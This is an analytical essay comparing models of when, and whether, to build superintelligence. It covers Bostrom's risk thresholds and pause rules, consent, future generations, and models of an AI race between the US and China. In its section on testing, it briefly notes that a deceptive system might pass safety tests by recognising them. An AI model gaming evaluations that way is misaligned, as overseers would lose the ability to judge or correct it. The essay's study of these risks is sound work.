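In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) considers a much larger gain in life expectancy than Jones does. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die unless researchers find a way to stop ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

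In his first model, Bostrom considers only whether building superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes that it would either kill everyone immediately or give everyone the yearly death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is around 0.07%. Anyone who kept that rate for life could expect about 1,400 more years, while the average person now has about 40 left. Building therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *q*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk *q* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%.

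The general condition for building is

*q* < 1 − (*w*₀*m*₁)/(*w*₁*m*₀)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a success, while *w*₀ and *w*₁ are the quality of a year of life in each case. If life after success were twice as good as well as 20 years longer, the threshold would rise from 33% to 67%. This is the same rule as 1 − 1/*V*. With 1,400 years of equal quality, *V* is 35.

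How far the 97% threshold falls depends on how people value extra years of life. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, so he also considers people who value each additional year a little less than the one before. At the rate he takes from health economics, they would refuse the coin flip, but their threshold would still be about 93%. Discounting lowers it more. If people care 3% less about each year further in the future, centuries of extra life lose most of their value and the threshold falls to about 44%. It would fall further for somebody who thinks life beyond seventy or so adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it, since much of what makes old age unattractive is illness, which superintelligence might cure.

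The comparison also assumes that medicine makes no progress without superintelligence. Readers in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that ageing research might extend lives anyway. If it added the same 20 years, the 33% threshold would fall to zero, because superintelligence would add no further years. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would be a reason to wait longer, and his later models include the option to delay.

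Other readers pointed out that a failure could be worse than death, for example if a few people used AI to enslave everyone else. If a failure would be as bad as life today is good, the 33% threshold falls to 20%, but the 97% threshold falls only to 94%. Most objections to Bostrom's arithmetic likewise matter a great deal if superintelligence adds decades to people's lives, and very little if it adds a thousand years. So the 97% threshold depends above all on whether superintelligence would give everyone such long lives.

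### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom says in a footnote that *q* can also stand for the expected share of people who die when superintelligence is launched. One reader saw an ugly consequence. Suppose a government could give 3% of people 1,400 more years by killing the other 97%. If it chose the survivors by lottery, everyone could expect to live another 42 years, two more than now. Almost anybody would call this an atrocity, but by the standard of life expectancy it is an improvement, and exactly as good as taking a 97% risk of killing everyone for the same gain.

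Bostrom replied that the model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and that he never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model also ignores how benefits and harms are distributed. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that a lottery leaves people with very unequal lives.

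The first part of this reply is fair to Bostrom, who says his paper does not support any particular policy. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is less convincing here, because the decision-maker in the model launches the superintelligence. Unequal results also cannot be what makes the lottery horrifying, since few people would feel better about it if the government killed everyone.

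The reader also argued that the gamble is worse than the massacre for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations. After the massacre, 3% of humanity could have children and rebuild, but nobody would be left if the gamble failed. Jones acknowledges that his model has the same problem. It treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for this reaction. A population can replace individuals who die, but it can't recover if everyone dies at once.

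### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but ignores most of their preferences. He suspects ordinary people would think it mad to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey to support this, but Bostrom has no survey showing that people want the trade either.

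Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". A surgeon needs the patient's permission, however good the odds are. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and proposes requiring at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the forum discussion, Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that the patient does make the final decision, and that an analysis of the odds can help whoever decides.

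That answer works for one patient. Superintelligence would be an operation on eight billion patients, including those who refuse it, and their interests conflict, as Bostrom points out. If success adds 20 years to every life, someone with 10 years left gains from a launch at any risk below 67%, but a child with 70 years left gains only if the risk is below 22%. At Lund's estimate of 40%, the launch would be good for the first person and very bad for the child. A government can't use an average over the whole population to decide whether it may impose that loss on the child.

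The decision is also unlikely to reflect the average person's attitude to risk. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the decision, and think such people are unusually willing to take existential risks.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's thresholds rest on a *person-affecting* view, which counts only what happens to people who already exist. An *impersonal* view also counts everyone who might live later, and extinction would prevent all those lives. The contrast goes back at least to Bostrom's 2014 book. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of that book, lists the person-affecting view as a reason for speed. In a note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned an impersonal analysis but left it for future work. Häggström thinks this is a poor excuse,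 because Bostrom chose which question to publish on first.

An impersonal view can also justify building superintelligence at some risk of extinction. If nearly all the value lies in the distant future, the most important question is whether humanity survives to reach it. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of long-term survival without superintelligence, and a 95% chance with a safe superintelligence that helps prevent wars and engineered plagues. The threshold is then 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5%. If other dangers cut the chance without superintelligence to 50%, and the chance with it stayed at 95%, the threshold would be about 47%. On an impersonal view, the decision therefore depends on how dangerous the world is without AI, while that danger has almost no effect on Bostrom's figure of 97%.

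In Jones's model, more concern for the future can raise or lower the threshold. When he lowers the discount rate in the singularity case with γ = 2, the threshold falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen life, because there is more future value to lose. If AI does lengthen life, the threshold rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation enjoys the longer lives. The second result shouldn't persuade many people, since it again relies on a population that grows faster forever.

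Some of Bostrom's critics reject his framework without taking an impersonal view. They say that people alive today want humanity to continue, so even a theory that counts only existing people should count that wish. Others in the discussion replied that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. How much the wish lowers the acceptable risk depends on its strength. Suppose the average person values humanity's survival as much as 40 more years of their own life. A gain of 20 years would then justify a 20% risk instead of 33%, but a life of 1,400 years would still justify a 94% risk. To lower that 94% to 20%, people would have to value humanity's survival as much as 5,400 years of their own lives. Someone might sincerely hold that view, but it requires far more than slight concern for the future.

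### The same risk, different advice

Suppose Ward and Lund come to agree that the risk of extinction is 10%. Ward counts years of life for people alive now, and expects superintelligence to add 20 years to each life if it succeeds. Lund cares most about humanity's long-term survival, and thinks success would raise the chance of it from 90% to 95%. Ward would accept a risk of up to 33% and Lund up to about 5%, so they would still disagree about whether to build it. New evidence about the risk would resolve that disagreement only if it moved their shared estimate below about 5% or above 33%.

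| What success brings, and how the decision-maker values it | Model | Threshold | Advice at a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% growth, γ = 1.5, life worth nothing only at bare subsistence | Growiec and Prettner | 0.28% | do not build |
| 10% growth, γ = 3 | Jones | 1.9% | do not build |
| 10% growth, γ = 2 | Jones | 4.9% | do not build |
| Humanity's chance of long-term survival rises from 90% to 95% | Lund's example | about 5% | do not build |
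| Infinite consumption, γ = 2 | Jones | 7.1% | do not build |
| 10% growth and life expectancy of 200 years, γ = 2 | Jones | 29% | build |
| 20 more years for people now alive | Bostrom | 33% | build |
| 10% growth, γ = 1.01 | Jones | 35% | build |
| 1,400 years for people now alive, later years discounted at 3% | Bostrom | about 44% | build |
| 1,400 years for people now alive, all years equal | Bostrom | 97% | build |

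## When waiting for safer systems is worth the delay

Bostrom's threshold of 97% applies to a government that must launch superintelligence now or never. If the government can also launch later, a 50% risk may be far too high to accept now, because a few years of safety research could make the launch much less dangerous. But people will keep dying while the research continues. For a single decision-maker with no rival, the best time to launch depends on how the reduction in risk compares with the deaths during the delay.

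### The stopping rule

In Bostrom's first timing model, everyone faces a yearly death rate of *m*₀ before the launch and a much lower rate, *m*₁, after a successful one. A failed launch kills everybody. The risk of failure starts at *q* and falls at rate *k*, so it is *q*e^(−*kt*) after *t* years. If the launch comes after *t* years, a person alive today can expect to live this many more years:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *q*e^(−*kt*))/*m*₁

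The first term counts the years before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times life expectancy afterwards (1/*m*₁).

Suppose the risk has fallen to *p* and the government considers waiting a little longer. Per year of waiting, the chance of success rises by *kp*. People also live through the extra year, which is worth a fraction *m*₁ of a post-launch life. Against this, each person has a chance *m*₀ of dying in that year, and with probability 1 − *p* the launch they miss would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

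*kp* + *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *p*)

so the government should launch once the risk has fallen to

launch threshold = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*)

Setting the derivative of *E*(*t*) to zero gives the same answer. If the starting risk *q* is above the threshold, the best wait is ln(*q*/threshold)/*k* years. If *q* is below the threshold, the government should launch at once.

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, to match life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years. With a starting risk of 50%, the rule gives:

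| Rate of safety progress, *k* | Launch threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | none |
| 0.03 | 44% | 4.1 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 0.2 | 11% | 7.7 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.0 years |
| 5 | 0.5% | 11 months |

(In continuous time, *k* = 1 means that the risk falls by 63% a year, and *k* = 5 that it falls by more than 99%.)

The wait is short at both ends of the table for different reasons. When research is very slow, another year of waiting barely reduces the risk, but one person in forty still dies during that year. When research is very fast, the government should wait for a much safer launch, but research makes that possible soon. The longest wait, about 9.6 years, comes at a *k* of roughly 0.08.

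Bostrom's own table agrees. He expresses safety progress as a percentage cut per year, and a cut of 10% a year corresponds to a *k* of 0.105, so his wait is 9.4 years instead of 9.5. At 50% a year it is 3.9 years, and at 1% a year he too gets an immediate launch. (One of his entries is a misprint. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

With *k* = 0.1 and a 50% risk, launching immediately gives people 700 more years on average, while waiting 9.5 years gives them 899, even though about a fifth of them die before the launch. On the same assumptions, Lund, who puts the risk at 40%, should wait about seven years. Ward, who puts it at 2%, should launch immediately unless research can cut the risk by more than about 70% a year.

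### How costly a year of delay is

A constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the harm of delay. Bostrom uses it because people who faced that rate every year would live another 40 years on average. But most people die old, so far fewer of those now alive will die in the next few years than the model implies. The 170,000 deaths a day he cites are about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. At that death rate and *k* = 0.1, the launch threshold drops from 19% to below 7%, and the best wait when risk starts at 50% doubles from about 10 years to about 20. The death rate of people alive today would rise as they aged, so the best wait is probably between those two figures.

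The same number gives an expected-value case for a pause. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of at most 0.8% of people now alive. A one-year pause is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. For Lund, who puts the risk at 40%, that means lowering it to below 39.2%. Somebody who thinks a year of research would lower the risk by less than that has a good reason to oppose the pause, and so does somebody like Ward, who puts the whole risk at only 2%.

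The best wait also varies from person to person. With *k* = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, someone with 10 years left to live would want to launch within a month, while a child with 70 years left would want to wait 14 years. Bostrom argues that a government that prioritizes the worst off should launch sooner than one that goes by the average, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake.

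### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom next changes his assumptions about how people value the years they might gain. The table below shows his results for a starting risk of 50%, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| What people care about | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
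| Later years count less, at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after a success is twice as good | launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Each added year is worth a little less than the last | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of living for centuries but barely changes how much the danger of dying soon counts. The effect is largest when research is slow. If life after the wait is also better, discounting can instead shorten the wait, since impatient people want the better life sooner. With progress of 10% a year and life twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

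Even an infinitely good future would not always justify an immediate launch. With a 3% discount rate and research that cuts the risk by 10% a year, a government should still wait if the risk is above 34%. Above that level, another year of research improves people's chance of reaching that future by enough to outweigh the losses from deaths and discounting during the wait.

The last row combines all of these changes, including a mild aversion to risk. Bostrom finds that if the risk falls by 10% a year, launching at the best time still carries a risk of about 21%, and this is nearly the same whether the starting risk is 50% or 95%. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the risk at launch is about 4%. So a person who accepts all of these assumptions, but thinks safety research is only moderately productive, should be willing to take a one-in-five chance of killing everyone after waiting less than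 15 years. Anyone who finds that unacceptable probably cares about something the model leaves out, such as humanity's survival after the present generation.

### Studying the real system

The analysis so far assumes that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up suddenly once developers have built the system they mean to launch, because they can then probe it, try fixes on it and use it to help with the research. He calls this a "safety windfall". The faster progress would not last, since researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

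He therefore divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 ends when developers have a system they could launch, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between then and the launch. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year during Phase 1. In Phase 2, it falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months and 25% for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% for five years, and to 2% after that. The first 1.3 years of the pause remove nearly half of the risk. At the 5% rate, the following five years remove less than a quarter of the remaining risk.

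If Phase 1 lasts five years, with progress of 5% a year both then and in the later part of the pause, Bostrom finds these best pauses:

| Risk if launched today | Best pause before launch |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 9.4 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years |

Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in his other scenarios because he assumes that progress slows at those points. The conclusion that a pause should last about a year therefore comes mostly from his assumed schedule. If the 25% period lasted three years instead of one, the best pause at a 50% starting risk would be a little over three years.

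### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the next version, the government can also shorten Phase 1. With a starting risk of 50% and the same five-year scenario, Bostrom finds that it should skip Phase 1 if it can, and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch then comes 3.7 years earlier than it would have without intervention, or 18.7 years earlier if Phase 1 would have lasted 20 years. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then take their time before using it.

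If the government skips the five years of Phase 1 research and then pauses for 1.3 years, the launch risk is 26%, compared with 20% if it completes Phase 1 before the same pause. In the model, skipping Phase 1 is worth the added risk because people get the benefits five years sooner. But if the starting risk is 80%, the better policy in the model is to complete Phase 1 and then pause for 2.2 years.

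The advice to hurry and then pause depends mainly on the assumption that researchers learn much more in a year with the finished system than in a year without it. If progress were a steady 10% a year, a government facing a 50% risk should wait 8.4 years in total and would have no safety reason to build the system early. The assumption is plausible, because engineers usually learn more from a machine than from plans for one. But the 70% and 25% are Bostrom's illustrative figures, not measurements.

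The model also places all the AI risk at launch, so developers can hold a finished system for a year with no risk from it. This leaves out the state hazard, which is the risk from the system existing at all. If that hazard were 1% a month, a pause of 1.3 years would carry a 14% chance of catastrophe. The pause would cut the launch risk from 39% to 20%, but the total risk only from 39% to 32%.

Bostrom allows for part of this problem by letting the ordinary death rate change when Phase 2 begins. Systems just short of launch might spread biological weapons or make a major war more likely, so in one variant the death rate doubles. In the five-year scenario, this leaves the best pause at 1.3 years if the starting risk is 50%, but shortens it from 5 years to 1.3 if the starting risk is 95%. If medicine instead improves so much that people have a life expectancy of 1,400 years before the launch,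 the best pause at 50% grows to 6.3 years. Merely expecting a medical breakthrough can justify a longer wait. If researchers were confident of cutting age-related decline by 90% within five years, most people could wait 50 years for a much safer launch and still expect to be alive.

### Letting tests decide

Testing can help a government estimate how dangerous its system is. In Bostrom's last model, the risk at the start of the pause is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. The probability that a system fails a test equals its current risk, so a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. A single test does little to distinguish those two systems, but it can distinguish both from one that is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If researchers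 tested a system on the first day of the pause, a pass would lower their average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%.

When a government can test the system, the best plan is a rule for reacting to results instead of a launch date. In the five-year scenario, a government without tests pauses for 1.3 years and launches at an average risk of 20.2%. With tests, Bostrom finds that it waits 3.2 years on average and launches at 17.3%. The wait is about a year if the system was initially nearly harmless, and five and a half years if it was nearly certain to kill everyone. In another scenario, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raise the average risk, because the government no longer holds back systems that are probably safe.

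The measured benefit is small, at most 3.6% of expected utility, partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent and insensitive tests. Even so, the result favours a pause that ends when developers meet a condition over one that ends on a fixed date. He adds that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results. A worse problem, which the model omits, is that a deceptive system might pass tests because it recognises them.

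### Counting future generations

Everything above counts only people alive now. On an impersonal view, ordinary deaths before the launch matter much less, and the main reason not to wait is that something else might destroy humanity first. Bostrom cites his own *Astronomical Waste* (2003) as showing that very long delays can be best on this view if they lower existential risk. This is because the future at stake is so long. If a good future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would make up for ten million years of delay.

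Humanity could not wait ten million years in safety, of course. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk that accumulates beforehand. As Bostrom summarises the result, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If *h* is the yearly chance that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other danger ends humanity's prospects, and the launch risk falls at rate *k* as before, the launch threshold is

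*h*/(*h* + *k*)

This is almost the same rule as the one for individual lives, with humanity's extinction rate in place of a person's death rate. Humanity's rate is probably much lower, so the waits are longer. With *k* = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, a background hazard of 0.1% a year gives a threshold of 1% and a wait of 39 years. A hazard of 1% a year raises the threshold to 9% and shortens the wait to 17 years. People who think the world is very dangerous without AI therefore have a reason to launch sooner, even if they care mostly about the distant future.

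People can give weight to both their own life expectancy and future generations. A reader of the forum version of Bostrom's paper recalculated its first timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. These people would still expect to live 1,008 more years, compared with 1,120 if they thought only of themselves. A modest sacrifice allows a long delay because life expectancy changes very little for some years on either side of the wait that maximizes it.

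Economic growth could also change the background hazard. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2020; later revised with Philip Trammell) argues that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but too poor to spend heavily on protection against them. According to Bostrom's summary, faster growth can shorten this period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk for a while. Suppose the period would last 50 years at a risk of 0.5% a year, for a total risk of 22%. If faster growth cut it to 25 years but raised the annual risk to 0.8%, the total would be 18%.

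Faster economic growth may reduce extinction risk, which would be a reason to accelerate even without a rival to beat. How well this argument applies to superintelligence depends on where the danger comes from. Faster growth helps with dangers that accumulate each year, because people spend fewer years exposed to them. If most of the danger comes from one launch, growth helps only if the extra wealth pays for safety research before that launch, and a faster economy may bring the launch forward.

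People who expect mainly economic benefits from AI should be far more patient than Bostrom's model recommends. Houlden (2024), in a forum post on Jones's growth model, explores what happens when pausing or investment makes AI safer and the economy also grows without AI. Jones's own numbers allow a rough version of this calculation. With γ = 2 and AI that brings 10% growth but no longer lives, Jones's risk threshold for a now-or-never decision is 4.9%. If the risk also falls at *k* = 0.1, the government should wait until it reaches 1.6%. That takes about 23 years from a starting risk of 10%, whereas Bostrom's rule with the same *k* would have the government launch at once. A year's delay loses only about 0.2% of the value of success in Jones's model, because ordinary growth makes people nearly as happy in the long run, compared with about 2.4% in Bostrom's.

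### Would the wait ever end?

Another objection in the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper is that a model that counts only living people may justify restarting the wait every year. Suppose the best plan today is to wait three years. Next year the average person will still have 40 years left, so the best plan will again be to wait three years, and the launch will never happen.

This objection is mistaken for the basic rule, because the wait depends on the launch risk as well as on life expectancy, and a year of research lowers the risk. A wait of 9.5 years becomes 8.5 a year later. The objection is stronger if research stalls. Suppose the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, with a death rate of 0.2% a year, and discount the future at 3%. They would refuse to launch at any risk above 4%. If progress stopped at a risk of 10%, they and their successors would decline to launch,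 while older and sicker people went on dying.

Bostrom describes a similar danger in a footnote. Each generation of decision-makers might prefer to leave the launch to the next, or the same people might keep putting off a launch they intend to make. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay if several actors could launch, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad control over timing.

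## What changes if a rival will build it anyway

A government without a rival can prevent or delay superintelligence by holding back. If a rival will build it whatever the government does, holding back changes only who builds it first and how safely. Suppose Ward and Lund's government has such a rival. The government can race or decline to race, either by stopping or by continuing slowly and carefully.

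### Comparing the two courses

The expected value of either course is the chance of survival times the average value of what the survivors get:

(1 − *q*) × [*wV* + (1 − *w*)(*V* − *L*)]

Here *q* is the risk of catastrophe from anyone's system, and *w* is the chance that, if there is no catastrophe, the government is first to build a system it controls. Racing raises *w* but usually raises *q* too.

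Suppose the government has an 80% chance of being first if it races and a 20% chance if it does not, and that it values its own success at 1 and the rival's at 0.5. If humanity survives, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 with racing and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 without it. Racing at a 40% risk of extinction then has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, the same as not racing at a 10% risk (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54). In this example, the better chance of being first can justify up to four times the risk of extinction.

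If the rival's success is worth 90% as much as the government's own, the averages are 0.98 with racing and 0.92 without. Racing at a 15% risk then has an expected value of 0.833. Not racing has the same expected value at a risk of about 9.5%, so about 5.5 percentage points of added risk cancel the benefit of better odds of winning.

| Value of the rival's success (own success = 1) | Average if racing | Average if not racing | Largest proportional fall in the chance of survival that racing can justify |
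|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

The last column does not depend on the initial level of risk. When the rival's success is worth half as much, racing is better if it lowers the chance of survival by less than a third. A fall of a third could be from 90% to 60% or from 45% to 30%. The government therefore needs to know how much racing adds to the risk and weigh that against leadership value.

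Ward, who puts the risk of racing at 2%, should race in both worked cases, because even removing the whole risk would barely improve the chance of survival. For Lund, who puts it at 40%, the choice depends on how far holding back would cut the risk. If the rival's success is worth half as much, Lund should race unless holding back would cut the risk to below 10%. If it is worth 90% as much, that threshold rises to 36%. A pessimist who expects a 90% risk on either course should race however small the value of leading is, since racing would not increase the risk.

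"Worth half as much" means halfway between extinction and one's own success, so the figure depends on how bad extinction is as well as on how bad it is to lose. Roussel and colleagues count a safe win as 1, a safe loss as 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe as −*C*, where *C* can be larger than 1. Losing is then halfway from catastrophe to winning if *C* is 1, and nine tenths of the way if *C* is 9, even though the loser gets nothing. An official can therefore dread a rival's victory and still put it at 0.9 on a scale from extinction at 0 to their own success at 1, because extinction would be so much worse.

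If a rival will build superintelligence anyway, keeping today's world without it is no longer an option. With *V* = 1.25, both courses in the first worked case have an expected value of about 0.68, compared with 1 for today's world, so the government may race even though it would rather nobody built superintelligence. The University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy describes a model in which companies may likewise keep racing when the expected value of success is negative, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Dziuda, one of the researchers, says "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

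The assumed odds of 80% and 20% also need defending. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would hardly affect who wins, partly because the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. Suppose a careful American programme still had a 70% chance of being first, and a Chinese success were worth half as much as an American one. Racing at a 15% risk would then be only as good as a careful programme at a 10% risk. People who argue for racing often compare it with giving up, which overstates their case when the real alternative is a modest slowdown.

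### A model of a race with China

In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, the blogger niplav (2024) put numbers on the comparison for the United States and China. The model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain quantity at random many times and averages the results. It uses squigglepy, a software library for such estimates. Extinction counts as 0, and 1 is the average value of a future in which an international consortium builds transformative AI without time pressure. The average inputs were:

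| Who builds it | Risk of catastrophe | Value if there is none | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, while the US does not race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| International consortium | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Racing scored 0.754 and not racing scored 0.722, which surprised niplav. Trying for the consortium scored 0.748 with a 10% chance of success, slightly worse than racing, and 0.774 with a 20% chance, better than racing. The post gives 20% as the chance needed to make the attempt better than racing, but niplav tested only those two values. On these inputs, the attempt equals racing at about a 12% chance of success.

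Commenters found weaknesses in the model, several of them large enough to change the result. One objected to its assumption that China is certain to get transformative AI first if the United States does not race. The United States might go more slowly and still win, or China might slow down too. niplav agreed but did not know how to model the options in between. By a simple estimate, not racing would be as good as racing if it left the United States a 24% chance of winning, at the same 10% risk as in a race.

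Another commenter pointed out that the model draws the American and Chinese arrival dates independently. niplav put China one year behind on average, with decades of uncertainty about each country's date. With independent draws from such wide ranges, a one-year lead makes little difference to who wins, and the results imply that the United States wins only about 53% of the time. The commenter suggested drawing a date for the United States and placing China about a year later, give or take a year. niplav then linked the two dates and reported no perceptible change. That is surprising, because the suggested change would have the United States win about 84% of races. Racing would then be worth about 0.82, and an attempt at a consortium would need a 38% chance of success to match it.

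The most important criticism was of the average risks of 10%, 20% and 15%. The commenter who had objected to treating China's victory as certain thought racing was so bad for safety that a Chinese system built without a race would probably be less dangerous than an American one built in a race, but called this debatable. The result is very sensitive to this point, since lowering the Chinese risk without a race from 15% to below about 11% makes not racing the better choice. The commenter's own similar model favoured not racing unless the inputs were badly contorted.

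niplav replied that the inputs were meant to represent the median reader's views. niplav's own estimate of p(doom) was about 60%, mostly from races, and about 45% without a race. With those risks and the post's other inputs, racing is worth about 0.35 and not racing about 0.47, so the model's author had reason to reject its main conclusion.

Another objection was that so many arbitrary inputs produce false precision, and that ranking the outcomes would be more honest. niplav replied that calculating an expected value requires probabilities, which a ranking doesn't provide. The reply is sound, and the exercise was useful because it let critics find the four-point difference in risk that determines the result.

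### Would the winner dominate?

The value of leading in AI depends above all on what being first would allow a country to do. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who also wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, argued that superintelligence would bring such an advantage. He made this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

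Aschenbrenner expects a country with superintelligence to have billions of automated scientists and engineers that could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this with the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems rapidly improved their successors.

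In his view, even nuclear weapons would not protect the loser. Better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile it had left.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain this much. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most capable people at all intellectual work.) They ask readers to imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country with level 30 might dominate one with level 15, but it need not dominate one with level 29. The winner would therefore need a long lead, and they give several reasons why a long lead is hard to get:

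- Each advance may cost more than the one before, while followers can train their own systems on the leader's outputs.
- Spies can steal a finished model. On a five-level scale of computer security, experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would keep out the most capable states.
- A country that sees itself losing can sabotage the leader's data centres or bomb them.
- Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics would limit how quickly the leader could build them.

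Self-improving AI could overcome some of these obstacles by quickly turning a small lead into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress also makes loss of control more likely, and a country that lost control of its AI wouldn't dominate its rivals. Their reply makes racing look riskier, but it doesn't show that a country that kept control would fail to dominate. They accept that none of their considerations is conclusive.

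Aschenbrenner also worries about spies. He wrote that China could easily steal the key algorithms, or the models themselves, from American laboratories, so he wanted security tightened at once. He disagrees with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly about whether the laboratories can be secured in time.

The two sides disagree more about nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The Gulf War cannot settle this disagreement because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

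Defeating an army is easier than controlling a country. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but did not get the governments it wanted. He thinks a country would need an unprecedented advantage to impose its values on a rival without doing morally unacceptable harm. A winner that cared less about such harm would need less of an advantage, so his argument gives more reason to doubt that the United States could impose its values on China than that a ruthless victor could impose its values on the United States.

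These doubts can move a government from the first worked case to the second. Suppose a government values its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 0.5 if the rival can then dominate everyone and at 1 if it cannot. If domination is certain, the rival's success is worth 0.5, and the government can justify racing only if that lowers the chance of survival by no more than 33%. If domination has a 20% chance, the rival's success is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, and the limit drops to 6%.

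Opinions of Aschenbrenner have been mixed since 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that critics called him more hype than insight, while investors saw unusual foresight in his essays and early AI investments. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 scorecard on a personal blog, rates his forecasts about computing and energy above those about politics. It also notes that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the tight security he expected. This matters for his argument because a lead is worth much less if others can steal or buy it.

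### After the winner crosses the line

A country that wins the race must still decide what to do next. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* challenges supporters of racing to describe their exit plan, and asks what good it does to reach AGI a year or two early and then let rivals catch up. An article in Lawfare concludes that the only finish line in an AI arms race is conquering a peaceful competitor, which would be a moral abomination and could lead to nuclear war. If the leader will not attack and the others catch up, the benefit of being first is temporary, and *L* is small.

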